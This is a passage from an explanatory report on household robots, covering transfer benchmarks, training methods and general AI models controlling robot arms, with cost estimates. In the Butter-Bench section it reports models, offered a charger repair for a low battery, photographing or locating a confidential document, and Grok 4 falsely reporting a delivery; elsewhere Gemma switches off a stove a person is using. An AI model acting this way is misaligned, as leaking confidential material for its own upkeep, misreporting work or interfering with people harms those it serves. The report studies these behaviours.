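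The most important result since then comes from September, when Figure tested whether Helix 2.5 could transfer its skills to 30 homes that had supplied no training data. The robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, succeeding in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 凤凰网's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). The scoring was strict. To pass the tidying test, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as a failure, according to 华尔街见闻. The homes and objects were new to the robot, but Figure had already trained it on all three chores elsewhere. The success rate is also well below the 90% that Rivière and Denain think would open a large market.

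The evidence of progress on other chores is weaker. Tau's robots vacuum, clean kitchen counters and take out the trash for $30 an hour in a San Francisco pilot open to 1,000 households, according to CBS News. A paid service is progress, but it doesn't show how often a person has to help the robot. A company in Wuhan announced a free trial of 100 household robots, and 闫 (2026), in *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial*, describes its promotional video, which shows one making stir-fried tomatoes and eggs. ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026) reports that a company says its robot can load washers, fold towels and chop vegetables. Two robots tidy a bedroom in under two minutes in Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, and McQuarrie (2026), in *Figure's Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy Showed Two Humanoids Making a Bed*, lists taking out trash among their jobs.

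The last column below applies Epoch AI's categories to these later results. It is an inference, not Epoch AI's own update.

| Chore | Rating in February | Reasonable rating in December |
|---|---|---|
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Early research stage, since a video of one dish doesn't show that a robot can learn recipes |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | No change |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Pilot deployment for counters, significant limits for the whole job |
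| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | Pilot deployment, if Tau's robots do it without help |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Validated in lab, with better evidence of transfer for towels |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Validated in lab, with better evidence of transfer for beds |

These results favour narrow machines for now. The towel-folding robots reached 99% with uniform towels in commercial use, while Figure's more versatile robot reached 56% in ordinary homes. Holson has nevertheless shortened his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six.

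### Ways to keep the robot narrow

Someone who expects robots to stay narrow can accept that homes vary and still deny that a robot has to handle all the variety.

Changing the home is one option. Ohio State News points out that owners of robot vacuums already clear cables and small furniture off the floor. A household with two dishwashers could take clean plates from one and put dirty plates in the other, so nobody would have to unload them into a cupboard. Such changes make sense for daily chores. They don't help much with rare ones, because each would need its own change, and few people will rebuild a cupboard for a job that comes up twice a year.

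Connected appliances could help a robot with more chores at once by signalling whether the oven is on or the washing has finished. *HomeLoop* (2026) tests this idea in simulated homes. The AI model Gemma directed the robot and succeeded in 60% of cases in the main house, but in only 42% when it attempted the same chores in ten other homes. The devices therefore didn't make the homes similar enough for success in one to carry over to the others.

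The robot could also ask its owner. This works when it lacks information, such as where the big pan goes, but not when it can't grip the pan. Asking also takes the owner's time. In the frequency model above, a robot that can do 20 chores fails about 44 of every 100 requests. If a household makes 100 requests a week and each failure leads to a two-minute conversation, the owner loses almost an hour and a half a week. The robot also has to know when to ask. In seven of the eight extra homes where *HomeLoop* tested a resident's cooking, Gemma switched off the stove while the person was using it.

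A remote worker, like those who help NEO, can supply both the missing knowledge and the missing skill. At $19 an hour, a worker needed for 5% of the robot's working time adds 95 cents per robot-hour, about as much as a share of a data-centre chip. A worker needed for 44% of the time adds $8.36. Remote help is therefore a good way to handle rare chores once the robot can do the common ones alone, but it is expensive if the robot still needs help with those.

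But every robot sold adds to the maker's wage bill, so the maker has a growing incentive to automate the remote worker's job. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* places much of that job in the planning layer, which a general AI model could take over even if the robot's hands could make only a fixed set of movements.

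## Whether robots trained on many tasks handle new ones

If practice on some chores taught a robot to do others, its maker wouldn't have to add chores one at a time. The economic argument depends heavily on whether this happens, because most rare chores are worth automating only if adding them costs almost nothing.

The evidence is easy to misread because people use "generalise" for three different abilities. A robot might do a familiar chore in an unfamiliar home, learn a new chore from 30 examples instead of 200, or do a new chore without any examples (zero-shot). Robots have made clear progress on the first two, but they are still poor at chores for which they have no examples.

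### How developers train a robot model

Training usually starts with a vision-language model that has never controlled a robot. It has learned from pictures and text on the web, so it can already match the word "mug" to a picture of one. In July 2023 Google announced RT-2, a model of this kind trained to produce robot movements directly. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, compares RT-2 with GPT-3, the 2020 language model that could translate and answer trivia questions without separate training for each task.

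Developers then collect demonstrations. Typically, a person teleoperates a robot through a task while a computer records the camera images, the positions of the joints and the commands. Somebody labels the recording, for example "fold the towel". Developers adjust the model's parameters to maximise the average of

log *P*(*a* | *o*, *ℓ*),

where *a* is the next stretch of movement in the recording, *o* is what the cameras and joints registered just before it, and *ℓ* is the label. In other words, the model scores well if it considers the demonstrator's actual movements likely.

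In *π0.7*, Physical Intelligence explains that the smaller network that controls movement can read everything in the vision-language model, but its errors don't change that model's parameters. This keeps the larger model's training more stable. Developers often then fine-tune the whole system, training it further on the task a particular customer cares about.

Poor demonstrations can still be useful. Physical Intelligence also trained π0.7 on failures and clumsy attempts, with labels for speed, mistakes, and quality on a scale from one to five. When the robot is operating, the software prompts the model for quality five and no mistakes. Without such labels, adding poorer recordings could make the model worse.

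Practice on one task might help with another because tasks share parts. Suppose a household has 100 objects and the robot can do 20 things with them, such as lift, wipe or open. If the robot could learn the objects and actions separately, 120 lessons, one for each object and action, would cover all 2,000 combinations. In practice, how to perform an action depends partly on the object, since lifting a wine glass requires a different grip from lifting a pan, but even partial sharing would save a lot of training.

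A robot that always puts rubbish in the bin during training may also ignore an instruction to put it anywhere else. Physical Intelligence tested this by asking its robots to put the rubbish in the tub for dirty dishes and the dishes in the bin. Its older models struggled with this, while the newer π0.7 followed the instruction much more often.

### Toyota's comparison with specialists

The most careful test of broad training is *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025). The team, at the Toyota Research Institute, trained one model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations from more than 500 of the institute's own tasks and from public recordings. For each test task, the team fine-tuned this broad model on demonstrations of that task and compared it with a specialist trained from scratch on only those demonstrations.

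The team ran 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. The people running the real trials didn't know which model was in control, and they matched the objects to a reference picture so that every model faced the same arrangement. Each model had 50 attempts at each real task under each condition. Robotics tests are rarely this thorough. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* that researchers usually make fewer than 15 attempts per task. A robot that succeeds in eight out of ten attempts could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 44% to 97%.

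The table shows how often the fine-tuned broad model had a clearly higher success rate than the specialist. "Changed conditions" means the team altered things like the lighting or the positions of objects.

| Test | Tasks included in the broad training | Difficult tasks left out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Real robot, ordinary conditions | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Real robot, changed conditions | 2 of 5 | Not tested |
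| Simulation, ordinary conditions | 3 of 16 | 3 of 5 |
| Simulation, changed conditions | 10 of 16 | 1 of 5 |

In most of the other cases, the difference was too small to be sure of. Broad training helped most when conditions changed on familiar tasks, which is encouraging for home robots because conditions in homes change all the time. On the difficult tasks, success was too rare for a useful comparison, but the fine-tuned model usually completed more of the steps. It also failed strangely in one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, where the robot didn't move at all in 89 of 200 attempts.

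The saving in data was larger. The team's published trial data (2026) lists 229 demonstrations for setting a breakfast table, one of the difficult tasks. The specialist used all of them and never finished the job. The broad model got further on average after fine-tuning on only 15% of them, about 34. TRI's *pretrained large behavior models accelerate robot learning* reports that new tasks can take three to five times less data in demanding settings.

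A company that wants to sell only a laundry robot still has a reason to start from a model trained on hundreds of other tasks, because it would need fewer laundry demonstrations. Broad training therefore lowers the cost of a narrow product, at least if somebody else has already paid for most of that training. This counts against the premise that surplus ability costs money.

However, Toyota's results don't show that the model could do new tasks without examples. The team tested only the fine-tuned version on the difficult tasks because it didn't expect the model to succeed at them otherwise. Even on familiar real-world tasks in ordinary conditions, the broad model did worse than the specialists until the team fine-tuned it, although a data-processing error may have held it back. In *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies*, a follow-up from the institute, Lin, Arora and colleagues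 say that the available robot data still covers too few situations for such models to generalise well.

### New homes, a new robot and an air fryer

Physical Intelligence has concentrated on unfamiliar homes. It trained its 2025 model π0.5 to do household tidying using recordings from about 104 homes, then tested it in homes that had supplied no data. The technology site Hackster, in *Physical Intelligence's Vision-Language-Action Model, π₀.₅, Delivers a More Generalized Robot Brain*, reported the company's claim that such a robot could work in any house. In the company's tests, performance improved as more training homes were added, and with about 100 it came close to that of a model trained in the test home itself. This suggests a maker doesn't need data from every buyer's home, but the tests provide little evidence about chores the robot hadn't practised.

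The company tested π0.7 on 14 sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to the model. It followed the instructions much more reliably than π0.5 and π0.6 did. It could also do some short tasks zero-shot, such as pressing the plunger of a French press or wiping a pair of headphones.

π0.7 could even move a skill to a different robot body. Most of the company's laundry recordings came from a pair of light arms, and none came from its UR5e robot, whose two arms are longer and much heavier. When π0.7 controlled the UR5e, it folded shirts successfully in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced teleoperators, trying the same job on that robot for the first time, managed 80.6%. The model also gripped the cloth from directly above, which suits the larger arms, instead of copying the tilted grip in the recordings.

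A longer new task was harder. The company had a robot running π0.7 try to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, and it did part of the job after a few false starts but never finished. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, with instructions like "open the air fryer". Engineers then trained the planning layer on several of these coached attempts, without having to teleoperate the robot. After that, the robot did the task alone about as well as it had with the coach.

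Coaching could make rare chores much easier to add. Suppose an owner had to talk a robot through a five-minute job ten times. If the job takes the owner ten minutes a month, the robot would save the 50 minutes spent teaching it within five months. If the maker shared the lesson with every robot it had sold, as in Drexler's model of self-driving cars, the other owners wouldn't have to teach the job at all.

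The air fryer was not completely new to the model, though. The company searched the training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some related public data. *π0.7* describes the result as recombining known skills. That description seems fair, and the ability seems useful for housework, where a new appliance usually has a familiar door, drawer or button. When the company trained the model without the most varied recordings, performance on new tasks fell substantially, so variety in the training data probably helped.

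Developers still normally fine-tune models for dependable work. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence used fine-tuning to solve several of Benjie Holson's household challenges. In October 2026, the company announced a service that lets other companies upload their own recordings and fine-tune its latest models (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). A customer that packs online orders says each generation of the company's models, from π0 to π0.6, made its robots noticeably faster and more reliable. A model that worked everywhere without adjustment would make much of the fine-tuning service unnecessary.

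### Claims about scale

In November 2025 Generalist AI, a robotics start-up, announced GEN-0, a model trained on 270,000 hours of physical work, about 160 times as much as Toyota used. The company said that the model's errors after fine-tuning fell along a power law as the initial training data grew, so each tenfold increase in data removed the same fraction of the remaining errors.

A power law helps developers plan, but following it can require enormous amounts of data. In a hypothetical case where each tenfold increase in data cut a robot's failures by 30%, going from one failure in ten attempts to one in 100 would take almost three million times as much data. Generalist AI's result is therefore a reason to expect steady improvement, but not necessarily a robot that works every time.

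Generalist AI released its next model, GEN-1, in 2026 and reported an average success rate of 99% on a set of simple tasks where earlier models reached 64%, with about an hour of robot data for each task. A household chore would probably need much more data, because an hour is unlikely to cover the variety of pans, cupboards and lighting in buyers' homes. If an hour were enough, a maker could cover 365 kitchen chores with 365 hours of demonstrations, which would cost about $7,000 at $19 an hour. The robot would seem general to its owner even though somebody had shown it every chore.

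Dyna Robotics (2026) trained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours of video that people filmed from their own point of view. In its press release, the company calls the result the first true scaling law in robotics, although Generalist AI had claimed one nine months earlier. Companies choose the tasks for these announcements, so tests designed by others are better evidence of whether robots can handle new tasks.

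### Two benchmarks of transfer

*RoboCasa365* trained four models on 300 simulated kitchen tasks, with 100 human demonstrations of each, and tested them on 50 tasks, 16 of which were not in the training. The table gives average success for the best model, Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, and for π0.5.

| Type of task | GR00T N1.5 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single skills, trained | 43% | 40% |
| Sequences of skills, trained | 10% | 7% |
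| Sequences of skills, not trained | 4% | 1% |

The models did nearly as badly on sequences they had practised as on new ones. Most of the drop therefore comes from having to perform several skills in a row, rather than from failing to transfer skills to new sequences.

The team also fine-tuned GR00T N1.5 on the 16 new sequences. With 50 demonstrations of each, it succeeded 23% of the time if it had gone through the broad training and 11% if it hadn't. With 500, the figures were 42% and 33%. Averaged over all 50 tasks, the broad training helped about as much as tripling the number of demonstrations, which is close to Toyota's estimate.

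Success also depended on the data used in the broad training. The 23% came from a mixture of human demonstrations and a much larger number of computer-generated ones. With the human demonstrations alone, which covered 300 tasks, success rose to 32%. When the human demonstrations covered only 50 tasks, it was 24%. The 300-task set also contained more demonstrations in total, so the variety of tasks may not account for the whole difference.

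Fine-tuning can also make a model forget. In another experiment, the team taught the model single skills and then three successive groups of longer tasks, without retraining it on earlier material. Its success rate on single skills fell from 41.5% to 13.9% after the first group of longer tasks, and to 10.6% by the end. A maker that fine-tunes a broad model for laundry could therefore end up with a robot that does little else. The product would be narrow, as the economic argument forecasts, but because general ability takes continued practice to preserve, even if it cost nothing extra to acquire.

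*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) is designed to make it harder for models to benefit from having practised the test. It uses simulation to test models that learned to control the robot only from recordings of real robots, so they had never seen the simulated scenes. The 120 tasks involve moving objects on a table and vary in what the robot has to recognise, how it has to handle the objects, and how well it has to understand relations such as "left of" or "and then".

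π0.5 did best of the five trained robot models, with an average success rate of 28%. When the team replaced its normal instructions with vaguer ones for the same tasks, this fell to 15%. On the most complex tasks it was 13.5%, but π0.5 still earned 44% of the available credit for partial progress. The robot often started correctly and then failed to finish, which for an owner may be worse than not starting. (General AI models have also taken this test, with results that belong to the next section.)

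On two simple tasks, the team changed one condition at a time. π0.5 succeeded at least 90% of the time under every kind of lighting, even very dim or very bright. When the team moved the camera on the robot's wrist slightly, success fell to 60%. A maker can fix a camera in place much more easily than control a family's lamps, so some of these weaknesses matter less in a home than on a benchmark.

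These tasks are simulated, and RoboLab leaves out cloth and most work that requires careful control of force. Four of the models were also tested on real robots, and both benchmarks ranked them in the same order. This would happen by chance one time in 24, so it is some evidence that the simulated results reflect performance on real robots. *RoboCasa365* also supports the use of simulation, since adding its simulated practice to a small set of real demonstrations raised a real robot's success on four kitchen tasks from 62% to 80%.

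Both benchmarks tested models that are no longer the best, so their low scores are better evidence of where transfer fails than of what robots can do at the end of 2026.

### Learning from trial and error

Robots learn from demonstrations by copying them, whereas in reinforcement learning a robot tries a task repeatedly and learns from whether it succeeded. Until recently, developers mostly used reinforcement learning to improve robot models at one task at a time. In November 2026, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues tested what happens when the robot model π0.5 practises many tasks together (*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*).

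The main tasks were to pick up household objects in simulated rooms. The team varied the number of training tasks from one to 144, each combining an object with a room. They chose tasks at which π0.5 already succeeded about 30% of the time, then gave the model ten rounds of practice, with 20 attempts per task in each round. With 144 tasks, this made 28,800 attempts.

The simplest method trained the model to copy its own successful attempts. Two others added a critic, a separate network that learns to predict which movements will lead to success. One used the critic to choose the best of 32 movements generated by the unchanged model, and the other used it to help retrain the model to produce better movements.

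Practising enough different tasks also improved performance on tasks outside the training set, by up to 58 percentage points for known objects in new rooms and 39 points for new objects. The methods with a critic did far better on these new tasks than those that copied successes. But practising a single task often made the robot worse at picking up other things.

The type of variety also mattered. Practising with one object in up to 16 rooms hardly helped with new objects, while practising with many objects helped with both new objects and new rooms. Practice transferred between objects of similar shape, such as from spatulas to knives and from boxes to bowls. Wine bottles were an exception to the good results. After 144 tasks, the retrained model could lift them only 12% of the time, which was worse than before retraining. The original model lifted them 44% of the time when the critic only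 chose among its suggestions.

These results are promising, and household robots could in principle collect this kind of experience while they work. At a minute per attempt, 100 robots could make 28,800 attempts in under five hours each. But a simulator can automatically detect whether the robot has lifted the fork. In a real home, a person or another AI model has to judge that, and failed attempts can break things. The new tasks also required the same basic skill as the old ones. When Korniak and colleagues tried a second benchmark with more varied tasks, practice did not improve performance on new ones, and the methods differed only in how much the robot forgot.

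### Brooks's objection about touch

Rodney Brooks doubts that more recordings will solve the problem. In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he says humanoid companies hope their robots can learn hand skills from video of people at work, but argues that video leaves out what the hands feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. People with numbed fingertips can still see a match, but they fumble when they try to pick it up and strike it.

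Brooks adds that machine learning succeeded with speech and images partly because engineers already had good ways to capture sound and light, and that they have nothing comparable for touch. On this view, a million hours of video could contain very little of the information a robot needs to button a shirt, and a larger model wouldn't supply the rest.

His dated predictions are correspondingly cautious. In the list he has scored every year since 2018, he expects dexterous robot hands to become generally available no earlier than 2030, and an affordable robot that can find its way around almost any US home no earlier than 2035. In January 2026 he added that deployable robots will remain far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036.

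One reply is that cameras can replace more of touch than people assumed, as Holson's key and peanut butter tests suggested. π0.7 peels vegetables and folds shirts with simple two-fingered grippers. A wrist camera can show cloth slipping or a peeler losing contact, which would also explain why moving that camera lowered π0.5's performance so much in RoboLab. Brooks can fairly answer that a robot relying on sight will struggle when its own fingers block the view, such as when it feels for something at the back of a drawer.

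Another reply is that makers can add a sense of touch. Many robot demonstrations already record joint positions and commands as well as images, and a company could fit pressure sensors to the grippers. That would answer the objection to training on video, but the company would have to collect a lot of new data, because the existing million hours of video contain no pressure readings.

Housework also doesn't require hands as good as a person's. A slow robot with two fingers on each hand could load most dishwashers, even if it could never thread a needle. So Brooks could be right about dexterity in 2036 and the scope forecast could still be false, because it concerns ordinary chores rather than hands. His objection is more convincing for delicate jobs like fastening a child's buttons than for tidying or handling towels, where robots have already transferred their skills to unfamiliar homes.

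Recent benchmarks don't test his objection directly, since RoboLab leaves out most force-sensitive tasks and Korniak and colleagues mainly tested picking things up. A better test would be whether a robot without touch sensors could fasten unfamiliar clothes or wash slippery glasses in homes it had never seen, with enough attempts to measure how often it broke things.

The dispute about hands concerns how many physical skills a robot can learn and how far they transfer. Demonstration training scores a robot on how closely its movements match a person's, and the reinforcement learning study scored it on whether it lifted the object. Neither score measures human-like cognition, so a robot could do well on every test described here without having it.

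## General AI models in direct control of robots

AI companies have already developed general models for programmers, office workers and people who want companionship, and they sell access by the *token*, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. A robot maker could rent one of these models instead of training its own. Other customers would then cover nearly all of the development cost, and the maker would pay only when a robot used the model. This possibility weakens the economic argument, which assumes that a robot maker has to pay for general capability.

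Renting a model also makes it harder for a robot maker to leave out abilities its robots don't need. A frontier model can draft a contract, for example, and the robot maker pays the same price per token whether or not its robots use that ability. A smaller model would cost less, but smaller models are usually worse at housework too.

This reply to the cost premise works only if general models can do a robot's work. Companies already use these models for planning, and in 2026 several teams tested whether the models could also control a robot's arms.

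### Passing the butter

An early test put general models in charge of only the planning. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) connected six models in turn to a TurtleBot 4, which is essentially a robot vacuum with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray. The robot worked in the office of the researchers' company, Andon Labs, which tests AI in everyday settings. The model could drive, rotate, take a photograph, go to a point on a map, or exchange messages with people. The table shows the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did best.

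| Subtask | What the robot had to do | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Drive to the exit and find some packages | 100% | 100% |
| Infer | Work out which package contained butter | 40% | 100% |
| Absence | Notice that a person had left their desk, then ask or look for them | 0% | 100% |
| Wait | Stay until the person confirmed taking the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Plan | Reach the kitchen in stages of at most four metres | 40% | 100% |
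| Whole job | Collect the butter, deliver it and return to the charger within 15 minutes | 40% | 100% |
| Average | | 40% | 95% |

The human results came from three operators who steered the same robot through a web page without knowing the office layout. Each model had only five attempts at each of six subtasks, so Gemini's 40% represents 12 successes in 30 attempts. A version of Gemini that Google had trained specifically for robots averaged only 27%. No model detected that the person had left their desk. Grok 4 reported that the butter had arrived, then sent the robot to its charger six seconds later.

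These models are more than a year old, and no scores for newer ones appear to be public. The closest later result is in *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in July. General models steered a four-legged robot through eleven navigation tasks, such as crossing a maze and returning to the start. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 54 out of 100. The tasks differ too much from Butter-Bench for a direct comparison, but navigation was clearly still a weakness.

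### What the distressed text shows

While Andon Labs was still developing its test, the robot's battery ran low and the charging dock malfunctioned. Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older Anthropic model, repeatedly received the same instruction to dock. At first it sensibly reported that the battery was at 19% and recommended that somebody check the dock. Later it wrote pages of exaggerated text, including a statement that the system had achieved consciousness, notes from a therapy session about "docking anxiety", and a musical to the tune of "Memory" from *Cats*.

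Much of this is comedy, and one line comes from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The model had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it may have continued a log of repeated failures the way a comic writer would. Nobody has tested that explanation, but it doesn't require the model to fear running out of power.

Refuting the mind forecast would require evidence of a lasting state that changed what the robot did, and this text doesn't provide it. The dock was faulty, so the robot would have failed to charge regardless of what the model wrote. There is no sign, for example, that the model later refused a job to save its battery. Sharrock and colleagues couldn't reproduce the behaviour in newer models, although Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt. The model may still have had an emotion-like state, but its words alone can't establish whether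 it did.

The team's next experiment came closer to the right kind of evidence. They made models believe that the robot's battery was low and its charger broken, then offered to fix the charger in exchange for a picture of a confidential document on a laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture, perhaps without recognising that the document was confidential. GPT-5 refused to send one but told the team where the laptop was. The same request would have to be made to a fully charged robot to show whether the low battery made any difference.

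The incident still matters to the economic argument because nobody designed the theatrical voice or paid extra for it. It came with the model. A maker that rents a general model may therefore get some human-like display, and possibly some human-like traits, that its customers never asked for.

### One banana in eight turns

In November 2026, a team at Apple gave general models much more control. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji et al., 2026) describes AMP1, the team's *harness* (software that connects a model to a robot). AMP1 gives the model camera images, distances, a list of detected objects and functions for moving the gripper. It includes no ready-made skills for grasping or placing things, so the model has to write those itself.

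In one simulated task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 put a banana in a bowl in eight turns. In each turn, the model reasoned in text and wrote code, and the harness ran the code and returned the results.

1. The code fetched the instruction, the list of objects and two camera images.
2. The model measured the banana from points on its surface and noted the height of the table.
3. It planned the grasp. The middle of a curved banana can lie outside the fruit, so it chose the nearest point that was actually on the banana. A preview showed that the gripper would touch the table.
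4. It raised the planned grasp slightly, and the arm moved into position.
5. An image from the wrist camera showed the banana between the open fingers, so the model closed the gripper and lifted.
6. The gripper reading had changed during the lift, which suggested that the banana had slipped or turned. The model located the bowl again and planned a path high enough to clear its rim.
7. The arm carried the banana over the bowl and lowered it, allowing for about 7 centimetres of banana hanging below the gripper.
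8. The gripper opened, and the banana dropped into the bowl.

The harness rejects any movement that is too fast or out of reach and returns the reason, so the model can correct its plan. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which software checks each proposed action before converting it into robot commands. The general model makes the plan and chooses the movements, but ordinary control software still moves the joints.

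### General models against robot specialists

On RoboLab's 120 simulated tasks, AMP1 succeeded 85.6% of the time with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 82.8% with Opus 5.5. The leading VLA reached 49.2%, and the leading WAM, FLUX 3 Action, reached 42.9%. The general models had no demonstrations or practice. Vaguer instructions lowered their success rates by only two or three percentage points, while FLUX 3 Action's rate fell to 28.4%.

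The simulator paused while the general model reasoned, so the model was not penalized for being slow. AMP1 also received exact distances, whereas specialist models typically use only ordinary images. But when the team gave Opus 5.5 only ordinary images, without camera positions, it still succeeded 75.8% of the time.

The team then tried 12 tasks on real robot arms, nine times each. The table shows the successes for five of the tasks and for all 12 combined.

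| Task | π0.5 | FLUX 3 Action | AMP1 with Opus 5.5 | AMP1's average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a Rubik's cube to the left of a bowl | 5 | 9 | 9 | 94 seconds |
| Put a cube and a banana in a bowl | 9 | 9 | 9 | 182 seconds |
| Put the lemons and the orange on a plate | 0 | 0 | 9 | 190 seconds |
| Put every tool except the hammer in a bin | 3 | 2 | 9 | 403 seconds |
| Put an upside-down bowl on a plate | 2 | 0 | 7 | 484 seconds |
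| All 12 tasks, out of 108 | 30 | 49 | 104 | 280 seconds |

The totals of 104, 49 and 30 slightly exaggerate AMP1's lead. A safety reflex stops an arm when it hits something with enough force. AMP1 could clear the error and continue, but the same error ended a specialist's attempt. Without this advantage, AMP1 succeeded in 94 of 108 attempts, still nearly twice FLUX 3 Action's 49. Most of the drop from 104 came from packing cans into a bin, where AMP1's successes fell from nine to three.

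The specialists did well on the simplest tasks. FLUX 3 Action was as reliable as AMP1 at moving the cube and the banana, and about six times as fast. A maker that needed a robot only for simple, familiar jobs would have little reason to choose the general model. The general model did far better when the robot had to exclude one object or make room for a grasp. Neither specialist is representative of systems that engineers have perfected for one chore, such as those in the robots that folded uniform towels with 99% success.

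### Wooden spoons and hidden blocks

AMP1 also solved problems that a list of chores would be unlikely to include. When asked for a yellow block that was hidden from every camera, it moved the objects that might be hiding it until the block appeared. When a mustard bottle was 4 centimetres out of reach, it used a wooden spoon to tip the bottle towards the arm. It sorted metal brackets by weight with a balance scale. The upside-down bowl was too wide to grip, so in one attempt AMP1 pulled the plate up against the bin the bowl was on, then pushed the bowl off the edge onto the plate.

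These are the most impressive examples, and such tricks were unusual. Opus 5.5 pushed an object it couldn't grasp in 4% of 1,200 simulated attempts, but in 66% it measured a container before putting something in it, and in 39% it investigated why a movement had failed. Most of its advantage probably came from careful measuring and checking. These habits are valuable in homes, where small surprises are common, and they don't require motives or a sense of self.

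The choice of model mattered most. With the same harness, success on RoboLab ranged from 12.8% for a small Qwen model to 85.6% for Gemini. Anthropic's smaller Haiku 5.5 reached 51.6%, about the same as the best model trained on robot data, and the older Opus 4.5 reached 35.2%. Without the distances and camera positions, Opus 5.5 worked out the missing information by moving the wrist camera and comparing the images. Haiku 5.5 couldn't do this, and its success fell to 10.7%.

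A maker can partly compensate for a cheaper model with better sensors and ready-made skills. When Bagherieh and colleagues added routines for grasping and placing, the weakest model gained 17.6 points, but the four strongest did worse, by up to 7.5 points. The routines retried automatically after a failure and reported only whether they had succeeded, so a strong model couldn't identify what had gone wrong and correct it.

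### Learning by keeping notes

In most of these experiments, the model began every task with no memory of earlier ones. For RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, the team also gave Opus 5.5 a folder in which to save notes and code. It could practise each task up to 48 times and was told after each attempt only whether it had succeeded. Its success rate with the objects in new arrangements rose from 26.4% to 84.1%, without any change to the model's parameters. The best entry on the public leaderboard scored 68.9%.

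One task was to pick up a mahjong tile and stand it at the end of a row. The model wasn't told that the tile had to be the right way up, but it recorded which end was the top after comparing the final images from a success and a failure. It then learned to open the gripper earlier, and its success rate in new arrangements rose from 10% to 100%.

The 84.1% somewhat overstates the model's performance, because the team repeated the practice five times for each task and kept the notes that worked best on a separate set of arrangements. In a more realistic experiment, the model tried each of the 42 tasks once, in random order, while keeping general notes, which raised its overall success to 57.6%. After the first ten tasks, its success on the last 12, which it hadn't yet practiced, had risen from 24% to 47%. Learning new tasks also didn't erase earlier gains, whereas fine-tuning made GR00T N1.5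 lose its simpler skills.

Haiku 5.5 succeeded 19.8% of the time after its own practice, and 42.7% of the time with notes that Opus 5.5 had written. Notes are also easy to copy, so a maker could pay for an expensive model to practise a chore once, then send the notes to every robot it had sold. But somebody in a home would have to judge each attempt, as with reinforcement learning.

### The price of a task

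AMP1's successful attempts on real robots took 280 seconds on average. The arm moved for 69 seconds and was idle for the other 211, mostly while the model reasoned. FLUX 3 Action's successful attempts averaged 44 seconds, though they were mostly on easier tasks. In simulation, Opus 5.5 needed an average of 34.8 model calls per task.

The calls are expensive partly because each one includes the history of the task so far. Anthropic charges $20 per million tokens that Opus 5.5 writes, including its reasoning. New input costs $5 per million if Anthropic stores it for reuse, and reading it again costs 20 cents per million. As an illustration, suppose a task takes 35 calls, each of which writes 1,000 tokens and rereads 60,000, and that the task needs 50,000 tokens of new input:

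- writing: 35 × 1,000 × $20 / 1,000,000 = $0.70
- rereading: 35 × 60,000 × $0.20 / 1,000,000 = $0.42
- new input: 50,000 × $5 / 1,000,000 = $0.25

The total is $1.37. Bagherieh and colleagues priced the tokens that the simulated tasks actually used and got an average of $1.39 per attempt. Since 17% of attempts failed, each success cost about $1.68.

If the owner's time is worth $19 an hour, $1.39 equals a little over four minutes of it, which is longer than most people need to put a banana in a bowl. If a robot worked continuously at 280 seconds per task, the model would cost about $18 an hour. That is 18 times the cost of a share in a data-centre chip running DreamZero, and nearly as much as paying a person $19 an hour to operate the robot remotely. The comparison is rough because it combines costs from simulation with times from real robots.

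A maker could save money by using a small model for common chores and renting the general model for everything else. Suppose a household makes 100 requests a week, each as simple as one of the test tasks. If the robot's 20 built-in chores cover 56% of requests, as in the earlier example, the other 44 would cost $61 a week, or about $265 a month. In the example where ten chores cover 94%, the remaining six would cost about $36 a month. Renting the general model may therefore already be affordable for a robot that rarely needs it. If the price of a given level of ability keeps falling roughly tenfold a year, even the $265 would soon become a minor expense.

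The harness also affects the cost. Another system, Astranomy, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to choose one small movement at a time and cost $36.40 per task. AMP1's code can command a whole sequence of movements in one call.

A second study, *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026), tested nine general models on a real two-armed robot and found much lower success. Each model had at most 40 actions per attempt and could not write code. The study divided six tasks, such as stacking bowls and putting objects in a safe, into subtasks and gave credit for partial progress. The hourly costs below are derived from its figures.

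| Model | Average score | Minutes per subtask | Cost per subtask | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48.4% | 8.5 | $0.97 | $7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.5% | 1.9 | $1.67 | $53 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.2% | 1.7 | $1.22 | $43 |

Gemini did best but was so slow that it sometimes left the arms raised until one overheated. Full success was rare on most tasks, and most of the models would probably have got further if allowed more than 40 actions. The harness may explain much of the gap between this study and Apple's. On 30 of the RoboLab tasks, Opus 5.5 succeeded 25.3% of the time with Astranomy and 84.7% with AMP1.

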